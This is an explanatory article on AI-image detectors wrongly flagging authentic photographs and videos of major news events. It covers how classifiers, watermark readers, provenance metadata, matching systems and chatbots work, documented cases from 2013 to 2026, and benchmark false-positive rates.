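# When Detectors Call Real News Images Fake: False Positives on Authentic Images of Major Events

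## What counts as a false positive on a real image?

An AI-image detector is a tool for checking whether a picture came from a camera or a generative AI system, and whether anyone has altered it since. Fact-checkers run detectors on pictures of wars and shootings, social media companies use them to decide which posts to label, and ordinary users can upload a file to Google's Gemini chatbot and ask. Every detector misses some fakes, and detectors also sometimes produce false positives, which means they flag authentic images. An authentic image is a photograph or video frame that records a real scene and that nobody has altered in a way that changes what it shows.

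A false positive on a real image is hard to define because different detectors test for different things, and a flag can be correct about a file while giving people the wrong idea about the event.

### Five kinds of detector

The most familiar kind of detector is the classifier, a machine-learning model that learns from large sets of real and synthetic images and then scores how likely each new image is to be synthetic, usually between 0 and 1. Whoever runs it picks a threshold, and the classifier flags any image that scores higher. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.5 for the ten classifiers among the 24 detectors they tested in *WildAIGC-Bench* on pictures from news reports, fact-checks and social posts. The score comes from traces in the pixels. Nvidia's new video detector, for instance, looks for statistical and frequency patterns that often appear in AI-generated video,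 according to an overview by EBU Spotlight (2026). The score therefore depends on whether a picture looks more like the synthetic images in the training data or more like the real ones. A classifier can be used on images from any generator, including those that add no marks of their own, but its result is always an inference from appearance.

A watermark reader looks for a hidden signal that a generator wrote into the image. The best-known watermark is SynthID, which Google adds to pictures that its AI tools make or edit. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision as a statistical test that starts from the assumption that the image carries no watermark. The reader compares the image's score with the scores of *n* images known to be unmarked. If *m* of them score at least as high, the result is p = (1 + *m*) / (*n* + 1). With 9,999 unmarked images, four of which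 score as high as the new one, p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A reader that flags only images with p at or below 0.001 should wrongly flag at most one unmarked image in a thousand on average, provided the new images resemble the comparison set. A false positive in this test is an unmarked image that the reader flags as marked, regardless of whether the scene is real. Google's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, explains that a detected watermark means Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of the image. A negative result does not rule out the use of other companies' tools. OpenAI, Meta and TikTok now offer readers too, but each one covers only its own company's output, according to EBU Spotlight.

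Other labels depend on provenance metadata, a signed record of an image's origin and edits that travels with the file. The main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Each record must state whether the file was newly created, for example by a camera or an AI generator, or whether someone opened an existing file for editing. The credentials establish that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that a trusted party signed it, but C2PA says explicitly that they do not certify the information as "true". Platforms use such records to label images. Meta's systems, for example, read signals in the file when they decide on a label, and a photo editor that uses AI only to change a picture's size or colour may leave such a signal.

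Matching against known fakes compares a new upload with a database of images that already have a verdict. Gowal and colleagues explored a version for Google's own AI output, in which the system stores a short numerical summary of each image and later searches for similar ones. They found this approach more prone to false positives than watermarking, and the problem grows as the database does. Platforms still have a practical reason to want matching. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended that a label on altered media apply to every identical copy. But a match shows only that the new image is the same as an old one, or close to it, so if the original verdict was wrong, every matching copy gets the same wrong verdict.

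A chatbot's verdict is harder to interpret because it is a judgment of overall plausibility that may rest on pixels, a watermark, a caption or somebody else's post. Sometimes the chatbot calls a watermark reader and reports the result, but it can report the wrong one. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, showed that Gemini repeated its finding on the first file in a chat for whatever file came next, so it reported a genuine phone photograph as watermarked. Google fixed the fault by mid-July 2026. The Intercept (2026) had already received contradictory SynthID answers from Gemini about a single image. Chatbots may also rely on what they find online. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* found four cases in which the overviews repeated false claims from social media. Sometimes a chatbot uses information about the news event itself. When Yu and colleagues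 gave several chatbot models a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi flagged it, partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire, while GPT accepted it because the lighting and terrain looked right.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Suppose someone runs a detector on 100 authentic images and 100 fakes. It flags 8 of the authentic images and 60 of the fakes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
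|---|---|---|
| Fake image | True positive: a caught fake (60) | False negative: a missed fake (40) |
| Authentic image | False positive: a wrong flag (8) | True negative: a real image left alone (92) |

The false positive rate is the share of authentic images that the detector flags, here 8 out of 100, or 8%. Recall is the share of fakes that it flags, here 60%. These numbers are invented, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the chatbot models Yu and colleagues tested, came fairly close, with a false positive rate of about 6% and recall of about 57%. Raising a classifier's threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. When both fall, the tool wrongly flags fewer authentic images but misses more fakes. The chance that a particular flagged image is fake depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of fakes among the images being checked.

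Both rates also depend on which images the testers put in which row. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI labels in social media feeds, tested its detector on 100 real and 100 generated images, and then on 100 pairs of originals and AI-edited versions, counting the edited versions as AI images. Yu and colleagues also told chatbots to treat AI "enhancement" as fake, but said that ordinary cropping, compression and colour adjustment alone do not make an image fake. Under rules like these, a photograph of a real event that someone has sharpened with AI belongs in the top row of the table, so flagging it counts as a correct detection and accepting it counts as a miss.

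### Public salience

An error on a holiday snapshot and an error on the main picture of a killing each count as one false positive. The errors differ in public salience, which is how much attention an image receives and how much public judgment or action depends on it.

Reach and consequence often go together, but an image can have one without the other. Yu and colleagues included a picture from an advertising campaign by the fashion chain Mango, which had disclosed that it used generative AI. Many people may see such an advertisement, but it makes no claim about any event and nobody has to base a decision on it. Their collection also contains an edited photograph of a Chinese storefront. Someone had removed two parked vehicles and, as Dazhong News reported, submitted the picture as proof that a fire hazard was gone. Perhaps only a few officials needed to see that image for it to matter.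 The most salient images have both reach and consequence, and a picture can acquire them within hours.

### Three questions about one picture

Someone who asks whether a picture is fake may want to know whether AI was used to create or alter the file, whether the picture shows what was in front of the camera, or whether the event happened. These questions can have different answers. A genuine photograph with the wrong date can support a false story without any AI, which is why the reviewers for *WildAIGC-Bench* did not treat a false claim as proof of a fabricated image. Watermark readers and metadata provide evidence only about the file's history, but a reader who sees the word "fake" is probably thinking about whether the event happened.

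The gap is widest for AI-enhanced images, which are genuine images that someone has sharpened, enlarged or retouched with generative AI. In early March 2026, in the first days of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American fighter jets. A picture of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man, moments after parachuting from his jet, then spread online, and some media outlets published it. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found a SynthID watermark in the file, and the pilot appeared to have only four fingers on each hand (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*).

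AFP kept looking and found evidence that the scene was real. A video of it had been circulating since 2 March, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. An earlier copy of the picture on Telegram matched the sharp version, except that it was blurry and lacked the detail in the pilot's face. Detection tools classified the blurry copy as real. A plausible explanation is that someone asked Google's AI to make the blurry copy clearer.

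On this evidence AI did touch the sharp file, so the watermark reader was right. The picture shows what the camera saw only in outline, since the face and the hands are partly the software's invention. The encounter itself seems to have happened. A flag on the sharp version is therefore no false positive, while a flag on the blurry copy would have been one. (A matching system loose enough to catch resized copies of the sharp version might well catch the blurry one too.)

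The fact-checking site Snopes examined the same sharp picture and called it fake. Christensen (2026), in *Fake image of man in Kuwait confronting crashed US fighter pilot*, allowed that it might be an enhanced real photograph, but explained that Snopes treats such images as fake regardless. Snopes was also more cautious than AFP about the event, because it could not independently verify the blurry image or the video. The two organisations agreed about the file itself, which was the subject of Snopes's verdict, although AFP spent most of its effort on the scene.

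A warning matters more when the invented details are the ones in dispute. On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse. Trump administration officials said he had approached agents with a gun. The Associated Press reviewed several bystander videos and reported, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), that they show him with only a phone in his hand. Agents discovered during the scuffle that he was carrying a handgun.

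A blurry frame from the footage soon circulated in a much sharper version. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, ran that version through Gemini for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found a SynthID watermark. In it, one officer had no head and the object in Pretti's right hand resembled a handgun. A retired US general shared the picture on X in response to statements by two senior officials about the shooting. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, pointed out that the enhancement had put sharp detail where the original frame was indistinct. Software cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded; it can only add something plausible. The indistinct part of this frame included the object in Pretti's hand, on which the official account of the killing partly depended.

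People also shared the picture thousands of times, and Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. According to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), his office said staff had not realised in time that the image "had been slightly edited". So the same enhancement misled some people into seeing a weapon and embarrassed a politician on the other side of the argument. Flagging the image was correct, and viewers needed the warning, even though the shooting was real and the frame came from genuine video.

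Other enhancements fall between these two. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick describe a picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq that also had a SynthID watermark. The attack on the area was real, but the original picture shows the same scene with a far smaller fire and smoke column.

### Wrong flags and badly worded ones

A flag is wrong when it reports something false about the image, as when Gemini reported a watermark in a photograph that had none. A correct flag can do similar damage if the label overstates what was detected or readers infer too much from it. Recalibrating the detector will not fix that second problem.

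In 2024, Meta's label "Made with AI" appeared on photographs with only minor AI edits, which surprised the people who had posted them. The company changed the label to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The signal in the file was accurate, but "Made with AI" was a poor description of an authentic photograph with a small retouch. Anyone who took the label literally would have wrongly concluded that AI had made the photograph, which is a false positive.

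Grok, the chatbot on X, did something similar with the Kuwait picture. MEAWW's *Fact Check* quotes an answer in which Grok called it "fake—AI-generated" and cited the watermark, although the same answer mentioned real videos of locals helping pilots. A SynthID watermark cannot show that a picture is "AI-generated" in the sense of a scene made from nothing. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) is a better model. It explains that the Pretti picture came from a still of the real video and that AI had enhanced it, and it lists the details the AI got wrong. PolitiFact had called the same picture "AI-generated".

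A milder label can also be inaccurate. A Facebook page published an "AI enhanced" video purportedly showing Pretti's gun misfiring in an agent's hand. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) argued that the right term was "AI-generated", because the software had added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks absent from the original footage.

In some cases outsiders cannot easily tell a wrong flag from a correct one. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, while the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that the tool was at least partly at fault. But a poster's denial alone does not settle the question, since people can use an editing app without knowing that one of its functions uses AI.

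## Which real images of major events have been called fake?

When a picture of a major event is disputed, there is usually more evidence to check than the poster's denial. It may include a raw camera file, a second photographer who stood nearby, or older footage of the same room. This evidence often lets outsiders say with some confidence that a flag was wrong. In most of the cases below, a detector gave the wrong verdict or people made the accusation without naming any tool. In two cases from Tehran, however, the forensic analysis itself was invented or misapplied.

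### "Gaza Burial", 2013

Swedish photojournalist Paul Hansen photographed a funeral procession in Gaza City on 20 November 2012. His picture shows mourners taking two-year-old Suhaib Hijazi and three-year-old Muhammad to a mosque for burial after an Israeli missile destroyed the siblings' house and killed them, according to 1854 Photography's *Swedish photographer Paul Hansen wins 56th World Press Photo*. It won World Press Photo of the Year in February 2013, and people soon began arguing about how heavily Hansen had edited it.

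In May, Neal Krawetz, a computer scientist and digital forensics specialist, concluded in a blog post that the picture was a composite of several photographs. PetaPixel's *Forensics Analyst Claims That the World Press Photo Winner is a Composite* (2013) lists his evidence. The light on the faces did not seem to match the position of the sun, the file's metadata recorded several rounds of editing, and the people in the middle appeared much brighter than the others in a test called error level analysis.

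Analysts use error level analysis to look for uneven JPEG compression. JPEG makes files smaller by discarding fine detail, and repeated saves can discard more. The analyst resaves the image at a known quality and subtracts the new copy from the image to map how much each part changed. A part that has already been saved several times changes little, so it should look dark on the map, while a part pasted in from another file may look bright. But retouching can also make a region bright, and so can unedited sharp edges or fine texture. The analyst has to judge by eye which bright patches are suspicious.

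WVTF (2013) reported that the website ExtremeTech picked up the analysis and concluded that the photograph was "almost certainly" a composite of three others. 1854 Photography's *World Press Photo controversy* reported that Facebook users had shared ExtremeTech's article 17,000 times but World Press Photo's clarification only 130 times.

Hansen's raw file, the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor, settled the matter. Eduard de Kam, a Dutch expert in digital photography, compared it with the prize-winning JPEG. Some areas were lighter and others darker, but every pixel was in the same place, so de Kam ruled out a composite. This fitted Hansen's explanation that he had developed one raw file at several densities and layered the results to even out the light in the alley.

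Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist then at Dartmouth College, and Kevin Connor, with whom he had founded a forensics company, reached the same conclusion and went through Krawetz's arguments. The metadata showed only that Hansen had adjusted the file several times in Photoshop's raw converter. The argument about the sun rested on a mistake in geometry. Lines drawn between points on an object and the matching points on its shadow meet where the light source projects onto the picture. That spot can be anywhere, even below the ground, depending on which way the camera faces, so it cannot show how high the sun was. PetaPixel quotes their finding that error level analysis often marks authentic photographs as altered and misses altered ones. Krawetz answered that such errors are the fault of whoever interprets the map. That is a fair defence of the method, but it does little to help people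 who saw only the headline.

World Press Photo published the experts' findings and stood by the award. Few later cases have been settled as clearly, because investigators can rarely compare a disputed picture with the camera's original file.

### A confession on Myanmar television, 2021

On 1 February 2021, Myanmar's army overthrew Aung San Suu Kyi's government. The following month, an army-owned television channel broadcast a video in which Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of the Yangon region, said he had given Suu Kyi cash, gold bars and silk. His lips moved oddly, and several people who had met him did not recognise the voice. Viewers ran the video through the online deepfake detector Deepware.ai, which gave a 90% chance that an algorithm had generated his appearance, according to KrASIA's *Did Myanmar's military deepfake a minister's corruption confession?*. Results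 like this one spread widely online and strengthened a suspicion many viewers already had.

Sam Gregory, of the human rights organisation WITNESS, warned at the time against judging such an important video on a detector's score alone. The available copies were compressed and low in resolution, which makes detection harder. Gregory said the army might have kept the quality low to hide a fake, but he thought it more likely that Phyo Min Thein was reading a forced confession from a teleprompter. In Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?*, he attributed the small visual faults to compression.

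The evidence for authenticity is weaker here than in Hansen's case because no original file was available for comparison. It consists of expert judgment about compression and what the army was likely to do. WITNESS (2021) says only that the video "probably" was not a deepfake. MediaCommons' *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, a later commentary, more firmly describes the video as a forced confession that online tools had wrongly identified as a deepfake. Experts corrected the error largely through interviews and essays. WITNESS pointed out that the people who ran the tests did not know how detectors work and had no specialists to consult.

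Those viewers had good reason to distrust the confession, but the detector could not test whether it was true, since an authentic video can show a man saying false things under threat. If Deepware.ai had correctly classified the footage as real, the army might have cited that result to support the charges.

### A burned body in Israel, October 2023

On 12 October 2023, five days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli prime minister's office responded to accusations of propaganda by posting three photographs of dead infants on X. A spokesman had said that Israelis had found decapitated babies in a kibbutz, a claim the government later conceded it could not confirm. One of the photographs showed a charred body. After Ben Shapiro, a conservative American commentator, shared it, critics ran it through AI or Not, a free classifier, which labelled it AI-generated.

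Jackson Hinkle, a commentator with more than half a million followers, posted a screenshot of the result. The post had over 22 million impressions by the time ADL's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)* discussed it. (ADL is an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.) James Klüg, a YouTuber, posted the opposite result from the same tool, but his post had only 156,000 impressions. An anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a manipulated picture of a puppy awaiting a medical procedure and presented it as the original from which Israel had made its "fake".

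For 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*, a reporter repeated the test and also got a result of AI. Four other detectors classified the photograph as real. AI or Not itself classified the other two pictures from the Israeli post as real, although one showed the same burned body from another angle. Farid, by then at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the table leg and its screw were properly formed, whereas generators tended to bend straight lines. The shadows of a man's fingers, a white sheet and what appeared to be a gurney were all consistent with a single light from above. His own classifiers also scored the image as real. He concluded that no part of it was AI-generated.

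Farid's visual reasons depended on the limits of 2023 image generators, so they would carry less weight today. ADL researchers found stronger evidence against AI or Not's verdict by testing two copies of the photograph. The tool flagged the copy from the prime minister's X account but labeled a copy from Google's image search as human-made. Both copies showed the same scene, so a difference between the files must have changed the result.

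Evidence from outside the image also supported its authenticity. ADL cites the Jerusalem Post's confirmation that the pictures were real and that US Secretary of State Antony Blinken had seen them while visiting the prime minister's office. On 16 October, Atienza (2023) rated the claim of AI generation false in *Post Falsely Claim Image Of Burned Israeli Child Are AI Generated*. None of this proved everything Israel had said about the attack. Farid told 404 Media that he did not know what the photograph showed or when it was taken, and that identifying the remains was a job for a coroner.

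The company behind AI or Not issued a correction on X, saying that the result should have been "inconclusive" because the image was compressed and someone had obscured identifying details, and it refined the detector. The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023) reports that a post with the original screenshot had by then drawn more than 21 million views. The company's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, told the newspaper that he had wondered whether the service was adding to the confusion but decided to keep it running. On X, Community Notes, which are fact-checks that users write and rate, supported the claim that the image was AI-generated under some posts and rejected it under others.

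In a less famous case the same week, a detector hosted on the AI platform Hugging Face gave a score of 52% to a genuine New York Times photograph of a Palestinian journalist killed in Gaza. That is a false positive if the threshold is 50%. 404 Media observed that people can use a score so close to 50% to support any argument.

### Trump's raised fist, July 2024

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a campaign rally. Evan Vucci photographed Trump moments later with his fist in the air, surrounded by Secret Service agents. Someone then altered a copy so that the agents appeared to be smiling. Fact-checkers working with Meta rated that copy as altered, and Facebook correctly labelled it.

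Meta's matching system then put the same label on Vucci's genuine photograph. Kaplan (2024), in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, attributes the mistake to the similarity of the two pictures. They differed only in a few facial expressions, which take up a small part of the frame but change the meaning of the scene.

The wording of the label added to the confusion. According to Fox Business' *Facebook admits 'mistake' in censoring iconic Trump assassination attempt photo*, Facebook used the label to tell users that fact-checkers had reviewed "a similar photo" and found it altered. That was literally true, but the label appeared on the genuine photograph, so people took it to mean that this photograph was altered.

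Users on X circulated screenshots of the label, mostly as evidence against Facebook. PetaPixel's *Facebook Mistook a Real Trump Assassination Photo As Fake* (2024) likewise called the episode wrongful censorship. The photograph was easy to authenticate because the photographer was known and Meta could compare the two versions. Dani Lever, a Meta spokesperson, apologised and said that the label had been applied to the real photograph "in some cases". Kaplan said that Meta had worked quickly to correct the mistake and denied that political bias had played any part. He also admitted that the company's chatbot, Meta AI, had sometimes told users that the assassination attempt never happened.

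### Netanyahu in a café, March 2026

In the second week of the US-Israeli war on Iran, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Many posts cited a frame from his press briefing of 12 March 2026, in which one hand seemed to have six fingers. The sixth finger was the bulge of his palm. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, that Grok told users the extra finger was a classic sign of AI. On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a Jerusalem café in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands to show five fingers on each.

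Someone ran the café video through Hive, a commercial classifier, and got a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes how anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts posted this score as proof that Netanyahu was dead. Another post, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?*, gave a figure of 78.9%. Grok also called this video a deepfake. Even if the video had been synthetic, it would have been weak evidence of his death, because a living politician can publish a synthetic video.

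The rumour was widespread, but most of it cannot be blamed on Hive. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, cites a count showing that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That period began six days before the café video.

Several sources provided evidence that the video was real. The café posted its own pictures of the visit. PolitiFact's Tuquero compared the room with a video its designers had published in September 2025 and found the same beams and shelves. GetReal Security, which Farid co-founded, found no signs of AI in the sound or the picture. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analysed the video, but they read the date on the café's payment terminal as 2026, not 2024 as sceptics had claimed.

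BOOM also sent the video to WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. The teams used detectors for face swaps, lip movements, gaze and pixel inconsistencies, and judged the video very likely authentic. Some of their tools flagged the area around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed this to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket.

The reason for Hive's score is less certain. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit blurred the background, while the experts in Chowdhury's article suggest a phone's portrait mode did. In both explanations, software blurred part of a real scene and the classifier treated the whole video as synthetic. Hive did not answer two emails about the score.

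Netanyahu tried to correct the rumour the next day by releasing a video of himself outdoors. A Community Note called it fake because a ring seemed to vanish from his finger, which was probably a compression artifact. On 17 March he appeared in another video, this time with the American ambassador, and the two men joked about the number of fingers on each hand.

### Accusations without a named tool

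On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that verification work later confirmed the photograph was authentic. The paper attributes the accusation to these accounts and does not mention a detector.

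Iran's government has often dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and many of its opponents had learned to distrust whatever its officials post. In this case, their distrust led them to reject an authentic picture of a mass burial.

Other authentic footage has faced similar accusations. The New York Times reported that in October 2023 some people claimed that footage of a news conference by the director of a bombed Gaza hospital was AI-generated, although several sources had filmed it from different positions. Viewers also called a May 2025 video fake. It showed Palestinians queuing and cheering at an aid site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which the United States and Israel backed. Farid found no signs of AI in the video. Alimardani and Rigot consider the footage real but its message deceptive, because it suggested that Palestinians welcomed an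 operation that human rights groups accused of serious abuses.

People sometimes make a fake to discredit real pictures. In April 2024, unknown users used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, then circulated the result as proof that images of Palestinian victims were synthetic. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original. A detector that flagged the altered version would have been correct, but the flag would still have helped its makers cast doubt on real images.

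### Invented and misapplied analysis

On 1 March 2026 a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran, and Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims for a state-affiliated Iranian news agency. The Telegraph and The Guardian published his pictures. A user on X who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured overlays, or "heatmaps", of the photographs, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the pictures were "very likely all AI-generated". The overlays spread quickly and people cited them as evidence, but they probably did not come from a detector.

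A real forensic heatmap colours the parts of an image that a tool flags as irregular. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that two specialists did not believe the heatmaps they examined were real. Nikos Sarris, who works on media verification, found that the colours did not pick out any meaningful fault in the pictures. He added that detectors of AI-generated images usually score the whole image, while maps of specific areas are more typical of tools that detect older kinds of retouching. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of media, thought AI had generated the heatmaps themselves. The colour key read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

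The best evidence that the photographs were authentic came from a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who photographed the same scene seconds later from another position. The same wire service distributed both sets of pictures. Kouchari also posted his original and edited versions side by side on Instagram. The people stood in identical positions in both, but the edited version was heavily processed. Such processing can include AI-based filters, which may confuse detectors, as anlen and Alimardani note. The chatbots' answers may therefore have had some basis in the files, even though the heatmaps apparently had none. Kouchari wrote that he did not expect the comparison to persuade his accusers, and he later deleted the post, which had received 615 likes.

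The people who called a New York Times photograph fake used real software, but they analysed the wrong file. Arash Khamooshi photographed a huge crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square on 9 March 2026, after Iran named Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. That day an X account, the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute (ERFI), claimed the picture was fabricated. According to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*, ERFI pointed to a uniform noise texture across the crowd, oddly clean values around a fountain, and flags so evenly spaced that they looked copied and pasted.

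ERFI posted an error level analysis to support its claim. Indicator, a newsletter on digital deception, noticed that ERFI had run at least some of its tests on screenshots of an Instagram post. Some of the images included the app's buttons and text. Instagram compresses uploaded pictures, and a screenshot saves the compressed picture and the surrounding interface as a new file. Error level analysis of that file can show how the phone and the app processed the image, but not what happened in the square.

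ERFI also posted a colourful "normal map". In 3D graphics, a normal map records which way each point on a surface faces, so that the software can light it convincingly. Applied to a flat photograph, the technique only turns changes in brightness into colours. Craig Silverman, the journalist behind Indicator, calls this sort of display "forensic cosplay".

ERFI's thread drew more than 600,000 views. Several conservative commentators, including Eyal Yakoby, spread the accusation, and some accounts also claimed the picture dated from 2020. The New York Times replied on 11 March that the photograph was genuine, that Khamooshi had taken it two days earlier, and that ERFI had analysed a reposted copy and misread ordinary compression. PolitiFact also found the image authentic. By then, anlen and Alimardani write, the claim had taken hold among Iranians abroad.

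Better detectors would not have prevented either episode. Farid and Connor had called error level analysis unreliable in 2013, and ERFI used it anyway. The people who shared the heatmaps and the coloured maps could not tell whether the maps meant anything, and the results matched what many of them already thought about Iranian state media or the New York Times.

### The known cases

| Image | Verdict and its source | Main evidence of authenticity | Correction |
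|---|---|---|---|
| "Gaza Burial", 2013 | Composite, from error level analysis and other tests | Pixel positions match the raw file | World Press Photo published expert findings |
| Myanmar confession, 2021 | 90% likely deepfake, from Deepware.ai | Expert judgment that compression caused the faults | Expert commentary |
| Burned body in Israel, 2023 | AI-generated, from AI or Not | Farid's analysis, other detectors, press confirmation | Company changed the result to "inconclusive" |
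| Trump's raised fist, 2024 | Altered, from Meta's matching system | Known photographer and comparison with the doctored copy | Meta fixed the label and apologised |
| Netanyahu in a café, 2026 | 96.9% likely AI, from Hive | Café's own pictures, matching interior, expert analysis | Fact-checks and further videos; no reply from Hive |
| Graves at Minab, 2026 | AI-generated, from opposition accounts | Later verification work | Public confirmation |
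| Niloofar Square, 2026 | AI-generated, from apparently invented heatmaps and chatbots | Second photographer at the scene | Photographer's comparison, later deleted |
| Tehran crowd, 2026 | Fabricated, from tests on screenshots | Known photographer and date, fact-check | Statement by the New York Times |

This table cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because it leaves out authentic images that detectors judged correctly. Suppose people ran 10,000 authentic news images through detectors. A false positive rate of 10% would produce 1,000 wrong flags, and a rate of 0.1% would produce ten. Either number would be more than enough to account for the few famous cases.

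The table is also a poor guide to which detectors are worst. Hive appears in it because of one prominent video. Blachez and colleagues later tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war. Hive wrongly flagged none of them, while ScamAI, which is not in the table, flagged six.

A wrong flag usually becomes known only after someone publicises it and someone else finds enough evidence to refute it. Known cases therefore tend to involve images with famous subjects, professional photographers or several witnesses. During the crackdown on Iranian protesters in January 2026, people sent WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz that showed only the ground, because raising the phone higher might have attracted attention. If a detector flagged one of those pictures as fake, there would be no second camera angle, and probably no recognisable building, to prove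 the detector wrong. The picture might therefore never appear on a list of confirmed false positives.

Half of the cases in the table date from the first weeks of the Iran war. Detectors may have been making more mistakes by then, but more people may also have been using them, or more fact-checkers may have been watching.

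## How often do classifiers flag genuine news photographs, and why?

Two studies from 2026 measured how often detectors flag authentic news photographs. One tested five commercial tools on 15 pictures related to the Iran war, and the other tested 24 detectors, most from research groups, on 638 pictures. In both studies, the best detectors flagged almost none of the pictures and the worst flagged at least 40%.

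### Fifteen pictures from the Iran war

Blachez and colleagues ran the smaller test in late April and early May 2026 for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 authentic images from Google Earth's satellite imagery and from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press, the New York Times and the Guardian. They then used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two altered copies of each image. They asked for better lighting and a blurred background in the light retouch, and for a change in meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship, in the heavy edit. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted a score of 50% or more as a flag.

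| Tool | Authentic images flagged | Lightly retouched copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 80% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (7%) | 87% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% |

The five tools wrongly flagged genuine photographs in 10 of 75 checks, or 13.3%, though none of them had an error rate close to this average. The average also understates the risk of misuse, because someone who wanted to discredit one of these photographs could try all five tools and post the worst result. This would have worked for at least six of the 15 photographs and perhaps as many as ten. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images.

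The companies advertise much better numbers. AI or Not claims 98.9% accuracy on an academic data set, and ScamAI says its model generally achieves 95.3%. These figures may be correct for the images tested, but accuracy usually combines results on real and fake images, so a photographer cannot determine from it how often the tool will flag authentic work.

Fifteen pictures are too few to separate a very good tool from a mediocre one. If a tool's true false positive rate is *p*, its chance of wrongly flagging none of 15 authentic images is (1 − *p*)^15. At *p* = 18% that chance is still about 5%, so the clean results for Hive and Sightengine are compatible with true rates from zero to about 18% (a one-sided 95% bound). Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 authentic images without a single error, because 0.999^*n* must fall to 0.05. If the tool makes one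 error, the number rises to about 4,700.

ScamAI did worst, and by the same arithmetic its six errors on the 15 pictures fit a true error rate between roughly 16% and 68%. It does look worse than Hive, which made no errors on the same pictures. If the two tools were equally prone to error, all six errors would fall to one of them about one time in 32. The difference between Hive and AI or Not, which made one error, means very little. These estimates and comparisons assume that the 15 pictures resemble the ones people usually check, but the auditors picked them by hand from major outlets.

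The two cautious tools, Hive and Sightengine, also appear to have low false positive rates in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026), which tested each on 1,000 images. If half of those images were real, which fits the paper's precision figures, the false positive rate equals 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy, or about 0.6% for Hive and 1% for Sightengine. The real images came from collections of celebrity portraits, city streets, indoor rooms and everyday scenes, so these rates may not apply to a compressed picture of an air strike.

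### 638 photographs and 24 detectors

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu and colleagues, October 2026) has a much larger set of authentic images. It also includes 600 AI-generated or edited images, so readers can compare each detector's false positive rate with its recall. The comparison matters because a detector that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero.

Ten of the 24 detectors are classifiers, which the paper calls visual detectors. Six are "forensic specialists", image-reading language models that researchers have adapted to look for fakes. The other eight are general-purpose models of the kind used in chatbots.

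| Detector or group | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 11.60% | 27.62% |
| Forensic specialists (average of 6) | 17.79% | 38.67% |
| General-purpose models (average of 8) | 5.56% | 51.85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (general-purpose) | 1.41% | 46.50% |
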